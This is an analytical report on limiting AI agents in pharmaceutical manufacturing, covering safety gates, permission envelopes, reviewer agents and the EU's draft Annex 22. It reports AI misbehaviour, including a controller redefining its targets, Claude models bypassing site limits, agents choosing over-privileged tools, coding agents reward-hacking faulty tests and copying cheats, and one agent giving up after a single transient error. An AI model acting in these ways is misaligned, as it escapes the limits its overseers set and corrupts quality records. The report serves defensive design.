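A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, was also worse than predictive control at handling disturbances, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 2. When it had to reach new targets, it completed only 33 of 800 runs. The two language models ran with different sampling and reasoning settings, so the difference in their results could come from the models, the settings or both. The finding that language models handle disturbances worse than predictive control has some support beyond one model, but the factor of ten does not.

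The wording of the instructions caused part of the problem. They told the model to minimise the error without defining that error, and the model sometimes changed the targets to match the disturbed column instead of holding them fixed. It did this in six of ten runs at one operating point and five of ten at another, but in none after Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction. That test covered three operating points and one disturbance, so it is unknown how much of the overall gap better instructions would close.

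### What the gate blocked

In 200 gated runs, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590. It blocked 534 of these because the upper safety limit for the top product's purity was 99%, the same as the target. After most feed changes, the predictive controller settled at a purity 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above the target. The gate then classed the column as outside its limits and would block even a proposal to return to the 99% target.

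Rosenthal also sorted the 590 blocks by their effect:

- 318 replaced an off-target proposal with the correct target.
- 221 replaced the correct target with itself, so they changed nothing.
- 51 ended the run, because the gate had not yet accepted any target to fall back on.

Fifty of the 51 fatal blocks came from a single operating point, where the agent had behaved well without the gate. The first proposal there was the specification itself, and the gate rejected it in every run. The other block stopped a poor first proposal that the agent made when nothing had disturbed the column.

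The 318 useful blocks are weaker evidence for the gate than they appear. Only 56 of the 590 blocks had a cause other than the overlap between target and limit, so at least 262 of the useful ones came from that overlap. In those cases the gate stopped a bad proposal, but it would probably have stopped a good one too. Rosenthal's first remedy is to move the target slightly inside the limit. This should prevent the needless and fatal blocks, but it could also let through many of the bad proposals that the gate stopped by accident.

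### What carries over to a drug process

The design applies to any process that has a simulation, a list of limits and a way to change set points. Rosenthal names bioreactors and crystallisation as candidates but tested neither. The lesson about margins should also apply. A target needs to be further from the limit than the controller's normal overshoot, or the gate will block normal operation.

The numerical results are much less likely to carry over to a real plant. Rosenthal's gate used a copy of the simulation that served as the plant, so its model was perfect, unlike any model of a real dryer or bioreactor. The agent also received purity readings every five minutes, whereas many drug properties need a slower laboratory test.

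The fallback is also less suitable for a batch process. Keeping the last accepted target is reasonable in a column that runs continuously around a steady state, but a dryer that keeps its last temperature goes on drying and eventually ruins the granulate. The firm would have to choose a safe fallback for each phase of a batch, and sometimes that will be to stop and call an operator.

### Sugar chains on an antibody

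The closest drug example is Wang and colleagues' simulation of a bioreactor in which hamster cells continuously produce a copy of an existing antibody drug. The cells attach sugar chains to the antibody (glycosylation), and these chains affect how the drug behaves in the body. The share of antibody with one pattern, called G0, must stay within a set range. In the simulation, the lower limit is 35%, which is also the most economical value, so here too the target is at a limit.

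The controller mixes a low-glucose feed with a higher-glucose one. The faster the cells take up glucose, the lower G0 becomes. Wang and colleagues added random variation to the controller's output to imitate a learning system that explores, and put a predictive filter between the controller and the feed.

The filter checks whether at least one series of settings that starts with the proposed feed would keep the process within its limits for the next 15 minutes. If so, it passes the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest setting that meets this condition. The filter interferes less than Rosenthal's gate, which can only accept a proposal or fall back on an old one.

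Because the model and the forecast of disturbances are imperfect, the filter also needs a margin. In a first comparison, the average cost was 1.43 without a filter, 1.06 with a filter and no margin, and 1.28 with a large margin. The large margin prevented every violation but kept the process far from its economic optimum.

Wang and colleagues therefore had the software learn the margin. It tries a slightly larger and a slightly smaller margin, averages the cost over 48 readings for each, which takes four hours, and moves towards the one with the lower average. The margin settled at about 1.6% of the glucose-uptake limit. The average cost was 0.53, compared with 1.34 without the filter. When the researchers later reduced the disturbances by 30%, the software detected the change and learned a smaller margin.

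This is good evidence that a margin helps when predictions are imperfect. But the method treats a violation as a penalty to weigh against other objectives, and G0 still occasionally fell below 35%. In a GMP plant, each drop would be a deviation, and the firm would have to divert or reject the affected antibody. To learn the margin, the method also has to deliberately try smaller ones during production. A firm could allow that only if it had already approved, through change control, how far the margin may move.

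### Tuning an approved recipe

An agent can have much less freedom and still be useful. Brandner and Lucia kept the recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor and let reinforcement learning choose only the numbers in it. The recipe has three phases and 14 parameters, such as how fast to increase the feed, the target temperature and when to move on to the next phase. The policy uses the reactor's state to set the values for each phase before that phase begins. It cannot reorder the steps or add new ones.

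In 50 test batches, the tuned recipes violated no constraints and finished more than an hour sooner on average than a manually tuned recipe. Predictive control with a perfect model was even faster. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 policies that controlled the reactor directly. Only 58 completed all 50 batches, and the best of those violated a constraint in 1.54% of the observed states.

As with sampled tablets, zero failures in 50 trials does not rule out a failure rate of several percent. The reactor was also simulated and made a polymer rather than a drug.

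Still, this approach fits GMP better than free control does. A master production record already fixes the order of steps and gives ranges for the settings. A reviewer can check 14 chosen settings against those ranges much more easily than a long stream of valve movements. But the ranges must be valid in combination. Fourteen settings have 16,384 possible combinations of minimums and maximums, and testing each setting separately doesn't test any of these combinations.

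### A quality attribute that nobody can measure in time

In the antibody example, G0 must stay within a limit, but the filter constrains glucose uptake. A separate model relates the two. Earlier experiments support that model, but it assumes glucose is the only carbon source in the feed. If the feed or the cells change so that the relation no longer holds, the filter will keep glucose uptake within its limit while G0 goes out of range.

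The model also estimates the level at which G0 would eventually settle, so the antibody leaving the reactor while the feed is changing may differ from the estimate.

A margin helps if the firm knows how wrong the estimate can be. If the estimate can be off by two percentage points, the estimated G0 has to stay above 37% to ensure that the true value stays above 35%. Wang and colleagues suggest using data from earlier experiments to measure this uncertainty, but they did not do so.

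The estimate also needs regular checks against the real attribute. FDA lists full product testing at regular intervals, to verify prediction models, as a possible element of a control strategy. The agent should have less freedom when that test takes longer. If a laboratory result arrives after two days, a bad adjustment can affect two days of production before anyone knows, so it would be sensible to allow only small changes between results.

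### A simulation model that is wrong

A gate that tests an agent's changes in a simulation is only as reliable as the simulation. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a gate outside the drug industry, on machinery that winds thin film between rollers. A language model proposed changes to the controller, and each change had to pass a simulation whose parameters were deliberately wrong, by 8.3% to 50% according to the paper. For example, friction was 10 in the simulation and 15 in the "real" machine.

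A change passed only if it respected the motors' limits, improved performance, and still worked when the simulation's parameters shifted. After two rounds of changes, the error in the film's tension fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a predictive controller. This suggests that an agent can improve a process even when the model that checks its proposals is inaccurate. But the "real" machine was also a simulation, and the tension error does not measure how often the check passes unsafe changes.

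Shifting the parameters also accounts for only one kind of error. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameter values from uncertainty about its structure. If a dryer model has the wrong rate for the breakdown of the active ingredient, testing a range of rates would help. If the model leaves out the breakdown altogether, varying its parameters won't reveal the problem, and the gate will approve temperatures that ruin the batch.

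The gate therefore should not be the only safeguard. A separate high-temperature cut-out that uses a direct measurement works regardless of what the model predicts. The firm can also compare each 30-minute prediction with the later measurement and suspend the agent when the two diverge. This catches prediction errors for anything the plant measures, but detecting an unmeasured impurity still requires a laboratory test.

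FDA allows a firm to maintain the mathematical model behind a design space within its own quality system, as long as the design space stays the same. If a corrected model shows that the approved space includes bad combinations, the firm has to change the space itself and involve the regulator.

### A slow slide in admissible steps

Rosenthal's gate missed the start of every slide in which the agent followed the disturbed column. Suppose the bottom product becomes slightly less pure and the agent takes the new purity as its target. The gate finds that the column would be stable there for the next 30 minutes, with all nine constraints satisfied. Five minutes later the column has drifted a little further, and the same thing happens again. The gate allows the slide to continue because each step is admissible and no rule covers the series of steps.

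The gate prevented the worst outcome. In one case, the share of the light component in the bottom product rose from its 1% target to 69% without the gate but stayed just below the 3% limit with it. At that operating point, the gate cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.46 to 0.77. However, none of the runs Rosenthal checked for recovery returned to the original target within the hour. By the time the gate began to block, the last accepted target had also drifted, so the fallback kept the column at the wrong value.

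A limit on the size of each step has the same weakness. If an agent may raise the dryer's temperature by at most 1°C every five minutes, it can go from the approved set point of 75°C to 100°C in just over two hours. If a second limit kept the temperature within 3°C of the set point, the agent could not go above 78°C however many steps it took.

For some processes, even that is not enough, because the damage depends on the whole history of the batch. In FDA's example of a design space for drying, the permitted moisture changes from hour to hour. Granulate forms too much impurity if its moisture stays above the upper limit, and suffers too much wear if its moisture falls below the lower one. To enforce such limits, the gate must check how long the batch has been drying as well as its current state. Gradual drift across many batches also requires statistical monitoring.

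The fallback should also be a value that the agent cannot change, such as the approved set point. Returning to it may take care. In Rosenthal's first evaluation, 7 of 48 blocks stopped the agent from returning to the correct target. In one documented case, this happened because the simulation predicted a physically impossible flow on the way. None of the 47 comparable blocks in a repeat of the experiment stopped a return, which suggests the problem depends on the path of the individual run. A firm can address it by testing beforehand how quickly the process can safely return from different points within the limits.

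## Limits on what an agent may do in quality records

In the quality system, a firm limits an agent mainly through permissions, which define the actions it may take on each type of record. A gate on a dryer can check a proposed temperature against a numerical limit, but few entries in quality records can be checked this way. If an agent classifies a deviation as "minor", for example, the form accepts the entry, but whether it is correct depends on what happened at the press.

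One example is an agent for deviation triage, the first sorting of a newly reported deviation. In triage, someone checks that the report is complete, judges how serious the event is, and sends the record to the people who should deal with it. *Accelerating Decision Velocity* (Langer and Vuolo, 2026), an article in the magazine of the industry association ISPE, names triage as one of the main places where quality decisions stall. Staff first have to collect the batch history, the state of the equipment, the operators' actions and the materials used, often from separate systems.

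### How a record does harm

Suppose an operator reports the twenty minutes of heavy tablets and the agent mishandles the report. While editing the description, it might replace "twenty minutes" with "twelve minutes", the length of an alarm in the machine log, and staff would then set aside too few tablets. It might classify the deviation as minor, so nobody looks for the root cause and the worn part stays in the press. Or it might mistake the report for a duplicate of yesterday's and attach it to that record, so nobody investigates the new event.

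These entries all have a valid format, so a simple check on values would pass them. Permissions work well against the altered description, because they can block the agent's account from editing the operator's entry. They help less with misclassification, because an agent allowed to propose a severity can still propose the wrong one.

Gates are weakest when the agent fails to create a record, because they can only block actions that the agent proposes. The firm therefore has to make the agent's inaction safe. The quality system can create a record for every report before the agent sees it, prevent the agent from merging or dismissing records, and alert a person if triage takes longer than, say, four hours.

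### The authority envelope

An agent's authority envelope is the set of actions it may take without further authorisation. Drapeau recommends that drug firms define it by the functions the agent may perform, from observing to executing, and by the systems and data it may use. The definition should also list prohibited actions, state when the agent must stop, and name the person who remains accountable. GMP rules do not use the term.

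The envelope differs from the intended use, which describes what the system is for. The triage agent's intended use might be to propose a severity and a destination for each new deviation in tablet production, using the report and linked records, for a quality reviewer to confirm. This description doesn't specify whether the agent may write its proposal into the record or only show it on a screen.

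An agent's capability is separate from its intended use and its envelope. Installing a better model makes the agent more capable without changing either one. The firm can also widen the envelope without changing the model, for example by letting the agent enter a final severity.

Langer and Vuolo suggest specifying an agent much as a firm specifies a job: what it may do, what it may not do, when it must escalate, and who must approve. For the triage agent, the result might look like this:

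| Activity | Allowed | Prohibited | Stop and alert a reviewer when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Deviations, batch records, equipment logs and current procedures for tablet production | Personnel files | A source is unavailable, or two sources conflict |
| Draft | A summary and a list of missing facts, in a separate field | Editing the operator's entry | The report lacks a batch number, time or machine |
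| Classify | Proposing minor, major or critical, with reasons | Making a severity final, or lowering one that a person has set | The proposal is critical, the agent is unsure, or the batch has left the plant |
| Route | Sending the record to an approved queue | Merging, dismissing or closing records | No queue fits, or a record comes back twice |
| Approve | Nothing | Severities, root causes, CAPAs, closure and batch release | Anyone asks it to approve something |

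Some stop conditions are more reliable than others. Ordinary software can check whether a batch has left the plant and halt the agent regardless of what the model produces. A condition that stops the agent when it is unsure relies on the model's own estimate, and the model may be confident and wrong. A firm should therefore base as many conditions as it can on facts in its databases.

Permissions also have to be safe in combination, like the dryer's temperature and moisture. Suppose the plant's workflow automatically closes minor deviations at the end of the week. If the agent's severity ratings took effect at once, any deviation it rated minor would then be closed, even though the agent has no permission to close deviations. The firm has to trace each permitted action through the existing workflow to find such combinations.

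### When the agent may open CAPAs

Suppose the triage agent performs well for six months, and the firm wants to let it open CAPAs too. Drapeau argues that this creates a new situation that the firm must qualify again, even though the model, software and staff stay the same, because the firm originally qualified a combination of person, agent, version, use case and authority envelope.

| | Triage only | Triage and opening CAPAs |
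|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sort new deviations | Sort them and start the remedy |
| Records it may create | None | CAPAs from approved templates |
| Precondition | A new report | A person has confirmed the severity and root cause |
| Volume limit | One proposal per report | One CAPA per deviation, at most five a day |
| Result of a mistake | A reviewer sees a poor proposal | Maintenance staff receive tasks they should not carry out |
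| Still prohibited | Approving anything | Approving the plan, moving its deadline or judging whether it worked |

The precondition prevents the agent from acting on its own unconfirmed conclusions. The daily limit addresses a cumulative problem, similar to the distillation column's gradual drift. Each CAPA may look reasonable, but forty in one day would make the urgent ones hard to find.

When an agent opens a CAPA, it starts work that people can cancel. Approving closure is very different because it means accepting, on the firm's behalf, that the fault is fixed.

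Langer and Vuolo propose treating an agent's permissions, escalation rules, prompts and model as controlled settings with version numbers. When a firm changes one of them, it would assess the workflows that depend on that setting rather than revalidate everything. This is sensible for a new permission, whose effects the firm can trace, but less convincing for a new model version, because the agent's reading, drafting and classifying all depend on the model.

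### Least privilege and the agent's own account

Under the principle of least privilege, an account has only the permissions that its task requires. The triage agent needs to read many deviation records, but it does not need to modify them. It also should not inherit the permissions of the quality director in Drapeau's example, because the director has them by virtue of a role, training, qualifications and accountability that do not transfer to the software.

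NIST, the US standards agency, takes the same approach in draft cybersecurity guidance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each AI system a unique, traceable identity, its own permission policies, and only the permissions its role requires. It also recommends having procedures to reduce a model's access to data, tools or networks when an incident occurs.

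The guidance is voluntary and covers cybersecurity in general, not GMP. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the agency received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and was still working on its technical content in May 2026.

Megas and colleagues note that an agent may have access to data or tools that its user normally would not. A separate account for the agent does not prevent this. At a contract manufacturer, for example, an employee who works on one client's products could ask the triage agent for similar deviations and receive a summary of another client's deviations.

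One remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent's envelope and the user's permissions allow it. The tighter limit is the envelope when the director uses the agent, and the employee's permissions when the employee uses it.

US law also requires manufacturers to control who changes GMP records. The rule on automated equipment, 21 CFR 211.68, allows only authorised personnel to make such changes and requires checks on the computer's inputs and outputs. The rule is decades older than AI agents, and Drapeau acknowledges that applying it to them takes interpretation.

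An agent is not personnel, so on a strict reading an authorised person would have to make or confirm every change it proposes. On a looser reading, an authorised person could approve a type of change in advance, as when a firm lets a scale write weights directly into the batch record.

The looser reading seems reasonable for a summary in a separate field, but much less so for a severity. Severity is a matter of judgment, with no equivalent of the reference weight anyone can use to check a scale. FDA also expects the quality unit to clear an agent's output before anyone acts on it, so the triage agent may only propose a severity.

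A reviewer who reads an agent's summary will not notice an earlier deviation that the agent's search missed. To check the agent's input as well as its output, the firm could have someone repeat the search by hand for, say, one case in twenty.

### Why instructions are not enough

The firm could also write the limits into the agent's instructions, for example "never edit the operator's entry". This is easy, but it only makes a violation less likely. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says the same about instructions and training, and argues that the environment in which an agent runs must set the hard limit.

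Anthropic's experience supports this. In October 2026, it reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they could not finish a task (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The company considered the real-world impact minimal but heavily restricted what some of its web tools allow (Engadget, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

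Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* that agents in simulated tasks often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a less powerful one had briefly failed. Written instructions only partly reduced this tendency.

Something similar could happen in triage. Suppose the tool for adding a summary returns an error because the server is busy, but an administrator's tool that writes directly to the database still works. An agent with access to both might use the administrator's tool and bypass the checks that normally protect the record. An agent with only the ordinary tool would at worst leave the summary unwritten.

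In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested how far better guidance can reduce the problem, using eight models and the same 544 tasks for each. Each task offered three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call succeeded, so an agent never needed a more powerful one.

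The researchers ran the tasks with and without two kinds of guidance. One was an instruction to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. The other was a label on every tool showing its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. These are the results for four of the models, as percentages of tasks:

| Model | Used a powerful tool: no guidance | Used a powerful tool: both kinds | Completed without one: no guidance | Completed without one: both kinds |
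|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 57.0 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Guidance clearly helps, but even with it Kimi K2.5 used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than half of the tasks. Labels without the instruction often only delayed the problem, because the agent tried each standard tool once and then switched to a powerful one. The tasks were simulated, none involved GMP, and stronger models are now available, so a firm should not expect these exact rates. Results also differed widely between models, which is another reason not to rely on guidance, since the firm's next model may behave differently.

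An agent cannot choose to use a tool that its account has no access to. Someone may still configure the permissions wrongly, but a tester can try a prohibited action and see whether the system blocks it, and the result won't vary randomly as a language model's output does. Guidance is still useful within these limits because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, enforcement does not determine which of several permitted tools an agent will choose.

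### Can a second AI check the first?

Separation of duties means dividing an important task so that no single person controls all of it, which is why an investigator may not approve the resulting CAPA. An agent can undermine this rule even when employees follow it. If one employee uses the triage agent to investigate the heavy tablets and a colleague uses it to prepare the approval, the quality system records two people, but the same software selected and interpreted the evidence for both.

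GMP has no specific rule on what an AI agent may do in quality records. Drapeau infers from existing principles that firms should set these limits before they automate. Firms could record which agent and version contributed to each step, and prevent an approver from relying on the agent that prepared the investigation.

A firm might add a second agent as reviewer, but this helps less the more often both agents make the same mistake. Suppose the triage agent assigns the wrong severity to 5% of deviations. If the reviewer misses one in ten of these errors, 0.5% of all deviations still have the wrong severity. If both agents use the same model and misread the same kinds of case, the reviewer might miss six in ten, which leaves 3%. To measure how many errors the reviewer misses, the firm has to test it on mistakes the triage agent really makes, since mistakes invented by staff may be easier to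 spot.

Shared data can cause the same problem even when the models differ. If both agents search an index that omits deviations recorded before a 2019 software change, neither will find a case from 2017.

In an experiment reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program could not pass it. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Some cheated anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the answer needed to pass the faulty test.

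In one experiment, a reviewer agent approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it used the same model as the agents whose work it checked. A reviewer that shares a model with those agents can therefore still be useful. But this reviewer could see the whole program, and cheats of this kind are visible in the code. For a triage reviewer, checking whether a summary contradicts the operator's report is similarly easy. Noticing that a relevant deviation is missing is much harder, and the experiment did not test anything like it.

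Catching the cheats also did not stop them from spreading. After each cheat, another agent saw it in a shared record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) cheated too. In a separate experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

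A triage agent also works from a shared record of how the firm handled earlier deviations. If staff once classified several serious deviations as minor to clear a backlog, the agent may treat those classifications as precedents. Vaid studied only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages cannot predict how often this would happen in a plant. But a triage agent is supposed to follow precedent, so bad precedents are a realistic concern.

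Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected work from the shared record would stop cheats from spreading. A drug firm cannot delete entries from a GMP record, which must remain complete, but it can prevent the agent's search tool from returning rejected proposals. Marking an entry as wrong is a weaker remedy. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

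Starting each case in a new session should also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

A more independent reviewer would use a different model, start from the operator's report and run its own search. It would propose a severity before seeing the triage agent's answer, and any disagreement between the two would go to a person. Some checks do not need AI. A database query can count the same press's deviations over the past year and flag a "minor" classification if there are more than three.

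### Letting the procedure determine the next step

An account's permissions are often fixed, but a deviation moves through stages. Rombach and colleagues propose a design for pharmaceutical quality management in which the agent's options depend on the current stage. They call it neuro-symbolic because it combines a language model, which is a neural network, with explicit rules that software can execute. The rules determine which steps are available, and the model does the work within each step.

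With the heavy tablets, severity classification would proceed as follows:

1. The workflow software determines that the case has reached classification and makes that step available.
2. A mediation layer, which connects the rules to the model, builds a prompt from the deviation report, the relevant procedures and the severities of earlier cases.
3. The model proposes minor, major or critical.
4. The layer checks that the answer is one of these three and that a critical classification triggers the mandatory notification to the regulator.
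5. If the answer passes, the case moves on. If not, the layer explains which check failed and asks the model again.

The model cannot skip an approval or open a CAPA too early, because the software offers only the actions allowed at the current step. Rombach and colleagues call this compliance by construction. This is an advantage over monitoring that detects a missing approval only after the firm is in breach.

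The design does not ensure that the model's judgment is correct, and a wrong "minor" classification would still pass every check. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge this and would keep separate monitoring for such errors. They also acknowledge that software cannot formally verify the most useful checks, such as whether a CAPA addresses the root cause.

The retry step carries a further risk. If the layer rejects a "critical" rating because the notification is missing, the model can pass the next check either by adding the notification or by lowering the severity to "major". Vaid's agents similarly had a check they could satisfy in the wrong way. The firm could reduce this risk by sending the case to a person whenever the severity drops after a failed check.

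For uncertain cases, Rombach and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. The firm runs the model on past deviations whose correct severity it knows, then sets a cut-off low enough that the correct severity scored above the cut-off in, say, 95% of those cases. If the cut-off is 0.10 and the model gives a new deviation 0.62 for major, 0.31 for minor and 0.07 for critical, both major and minor remain plausible, so the case goes to a person.

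This is better than asking the model whether it is sure, but the 95% is an average over cases that resemble the earlier ones. Critical deviations are rare, so the method could miss many of them and still reach 95% overall. It also reproduces any errors staff made when they assigned severities in the past.

Other parts of the proposal are still research problems. Someone has to translate regulations, including their unstated assumptions and exceptions, into rules that software can execute. Rombach and colleagues know of no existing method for combining the rules of several regulatory frameworks. The design also needs accurate formal models of the firm's processes, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be too complex for low-risk work. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no tests, so the design has yet to be shown to be feasible in practice.

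A firm can adopt part of the proposal now. Workflow software can already require an approval before a case closes, and the easiest step is to apply such rules to the agent's account too, so that the agent can act only when the case has reached the right stage.

### What tight permissions cost

Each restriction on an agent leaves work for people. As Drapeau observes, an agent's economic value comes from delegation, and little of it remains if a person still does every search and makes every decision.

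In tests by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool without guidance, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, received three temporary errors, and reported the failure, although a second attempt would have worked. The least-privilege instruction raised completion to 32.0%, probably because it also told the agent to retry. For the triage agent, a precise rule such as "retry twice, then stop" would therefore be better than a general instruction to be careful.

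How much a firm loses by withholding a permission from an agent depends on how staff spend their time. Suppose a plant has 200 deviations a month, and triaging each one takes 30 minutes to collect the records and 10 to judge them, or about 133 hours a month in total. An agent that collects the records could save up to 100 of those hours without permission to change anything. Letting it also finalize the severity rating could save at most another 33 hours and would add most of the risk.

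Langer and Vuolo's account of triage suggests that collecting records often takes much of the time, but they give no measurements. They recommend that firms first measure their current triage times. If deviations mostly wait for a busy approver, faster searches will help little, and adding another approver may be safer than giving the agent more authority.

Restricting what the agent may read also limits the problems it can detect. An agent that sees only one production line will not discover that the same part wore out on another line last month. For triage, it therefore makes sense to grant broader read access than write access, provided the agent cannot pass on records that its user may not see.

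## Showing beforehand that an agent will keep to its limits

Before an agent works on real batches, the firm has to show that it will stay within its process limits and permissions. For ordinary software, firms do this with test scripts. A tester enters a fixed input, compares the output with the one expected from the specification, and records whether they match. For a program that calculates tablet yield, a script might enter a theoretical yield of 2,000,000 tablets and an actual yield of 1,940,000, and expect 97%. Other scripts would try a zero, a negative number and a missing value.

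A few dozen test scripts are good evidence about millions of later calculations, because the same code handles every number and will handle it the same way next year. PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, expects firms to validate each computer system before use and keep it validated for as long as it runs. It sets this out in the draft revision of Annex 11, the EU's GMP rules for computer systems.

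Such a script does not fit an agent that investigates heavy tablets, because the agent's steps and wording can vary between runs. The tester has no single expected output, and one successful run does not show that the next will succeed. Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that existing software validation still helps with risk-based testing, change control and audit, but was not designed for systems whose steps vary.

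Newer guidance mainly addresses how much to test. FDA's February 2026 guidance on computer software assurance recommends scaling the effort to the risk, as Suzuki (2026) notes in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. FDA wrote it for makers of medical devices, so it applies to a drug plant only by analogy. The industry association ISPE takes a similar approach in GAMP 5, its handbook for validating computer systems, and in a GAMP guide to AI from July 2025. A firm can use a risk rating to decide how many tests to run on an agent, but the rating does not define what counts as a pass when two acceptable runs differ.

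### What the EU's draft Annex 22 requires

The EU has proposed adding separate rules for AI in medicine manufacturing to its GMP guidelines, as a new Annex 22. EMA's inspectors wrote the draft with PIC/S. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* invited comments on it from July to October 2025, along with the revised Annex 11 and a revised chapter on documentation. The rules would also affect plants outside Europe that export to the EU, since they have to meet EU GMP.

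PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models that learned their function from data and that firms use in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, and they must be deterministic, always giving identical outputs for identical inputs.

For critical applications, the draft rules out models that keep learning in use and models whose output can vary. It also explicitly rules out generative AI and large language models. In non-critical work, a firm may use a language model if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs suit the intended use. The draft does not use the word "agent", but the exclusion covers agents built on language models because they are generative.

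For a model within the scope, such as the camera system that inspects filled vials, the draft sets out a sequence of work:

1. An expert on the filling process describes the intended use, including common and rare variations in the images, and divides them into subgroups such as cracks, floating particles, or vials from a different line.
2. The firm chooses its measures, such as the share of defective vials the model rejects, and approves the acceptance criteria before testing starts. These criteria must require the model to do no worse than whatever it replaces, such as manual inspection.
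3. Staff collect test images that cover every subgroup, and verify the labels, for instance by having several experts judge each vial.
4. The firm keeps those images away from the people who develop the model, logs all access, and records how many times it has used them.
5. Testers follow an approved plan and investigate any failure or any data they left out.
6. Reviewers check which features drove the decisions. A heat map might reveal that the model reacts to a reflection on the glass instead of the crack.
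7. The system logs a confidence score for each decision, and the firm considers having it return "undecided" when the score is very low.

The sequence is demanding even for a camera that inspects vials. If the test set contains only 20 vials with a rare type of crack and the model rejects all 20, the true detection rate for that crack could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The draft therefore requires each subgroup to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. It also says that test data should cover the "full sample space", which ISPE worries inspectors could read as a demand to test every possible input.

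The comparison with the existing process may be harder still. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they want to automate. To measure it for deviation triage, a firm could have a panel re-rate several hundred old deviations without seeing the original severities. The results would be useful even if the firm never bought an agent.

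### Four requirements that a language model strains

Drapeau argues that four of the draft's controls are hard to apply to a large language model. The first is independent test data. The developer trained the model on a huge collection of text that the drug firm cannot inspect, so the firm cannot prove that its test cases, or near copies of them, were not in it.

Drapeau overstates this problem when he calls independence unprovable, though it is serious for public or old material. The draft accepts test data that a firm captures after training is complete. Deviations that the plant recorded after the model's release, and never sent to the developer, cannot have been in the training data. A plant with 200 deviations a month would have 300 such cases after six weeks. It would have to collect new ones for each new model, and records written from a standard template might still closely resemble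 something in the training data.

A language model's decisions are harder to explain than a camera system's. For a camera system, software can estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the score. A language model can give a plausible reason for calling a deviation minor, but that reason is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the rating. The log of records the agent opened is firmer evidence, although it does not show how the agent weighed them.

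A model's probability for its next word also does not measure whether the sentence is true. A firm can calibrate scores against past cases when the model chooses among three severity levels, as the conformal method does. No comparable score exists for a root cause written in free text, which can be wrong even when it reads fluently.

Finally, change control assumes that the firm controls the model. When a supplier hosts it, the supplier may change the model, its hidden instructions or the surrounding software on its own schedule. The firm can write notice periods into the contract, or run a model on its own servers.

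### The case for exclusion, and the objections

The draft excludes language models without explaining why, but its requirements suggest an argument with five premises. Industry disputes each premise, at least in part. ISPE (2025) set out most of the objections in its comments on the draft.

1. *A critical application needs strong evidence before use.* ISPE accepts the aim but objects to dividing all applications into critical and non-critical. ICH's guideline on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree, and the draft does not define "direct impact". A proposed severity that a reviewer must confirm could fall on either side of the line.
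2. *Test evidence applies only to the system the firm tested, so the model must not change.* ISPE wants the annex to state what it expects of models that keep learning, and to let firms use them under controls that match the risk.
3. *A passed test predicts later behaviour only if the same input gives the same output.* Drapeau replies that drug makers already validate things that vary. A potency test that uses living cells gives slightly different results each time, and laboratories set limits on how much.
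4. *A firm must be able to check a model's test data, reasons and confidence, and a language model does not allow this.* ISPE proposes other measures, such as relevance, coherence and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened: a model that gives 90% to a right answer scores 0.01, and one that gives 90% to a wrong answer scores 0.81.
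5. *Human review cannot make up for the missing evidence.* For models within its scope, the draft itself lets a firm test less if it documents and monitors the person who uses the output. ISPE would extend controls of this kind to the excluded models.

The premise about identical outputs is the weakest, because variation is a reason to test more often and GMP practice has long included limits on it. The premise about checking the model is much stronger, and ISPE's measures only partly answer it. A CAPA can be relevant and coherent but still leave the worn part in the press. The Brier score needs a known right answer for every test case, and investigations often lack one.

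The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the draft's own comparison with existing practice. A firm could measure its staff's error rate, show that a language model makes half as many mistakes on new cases, and still be unable to use the model in a critical application. A regulator might defend this by arguing that a model's rare errors could be worse than a person's, but a firm could test that claim for each task.

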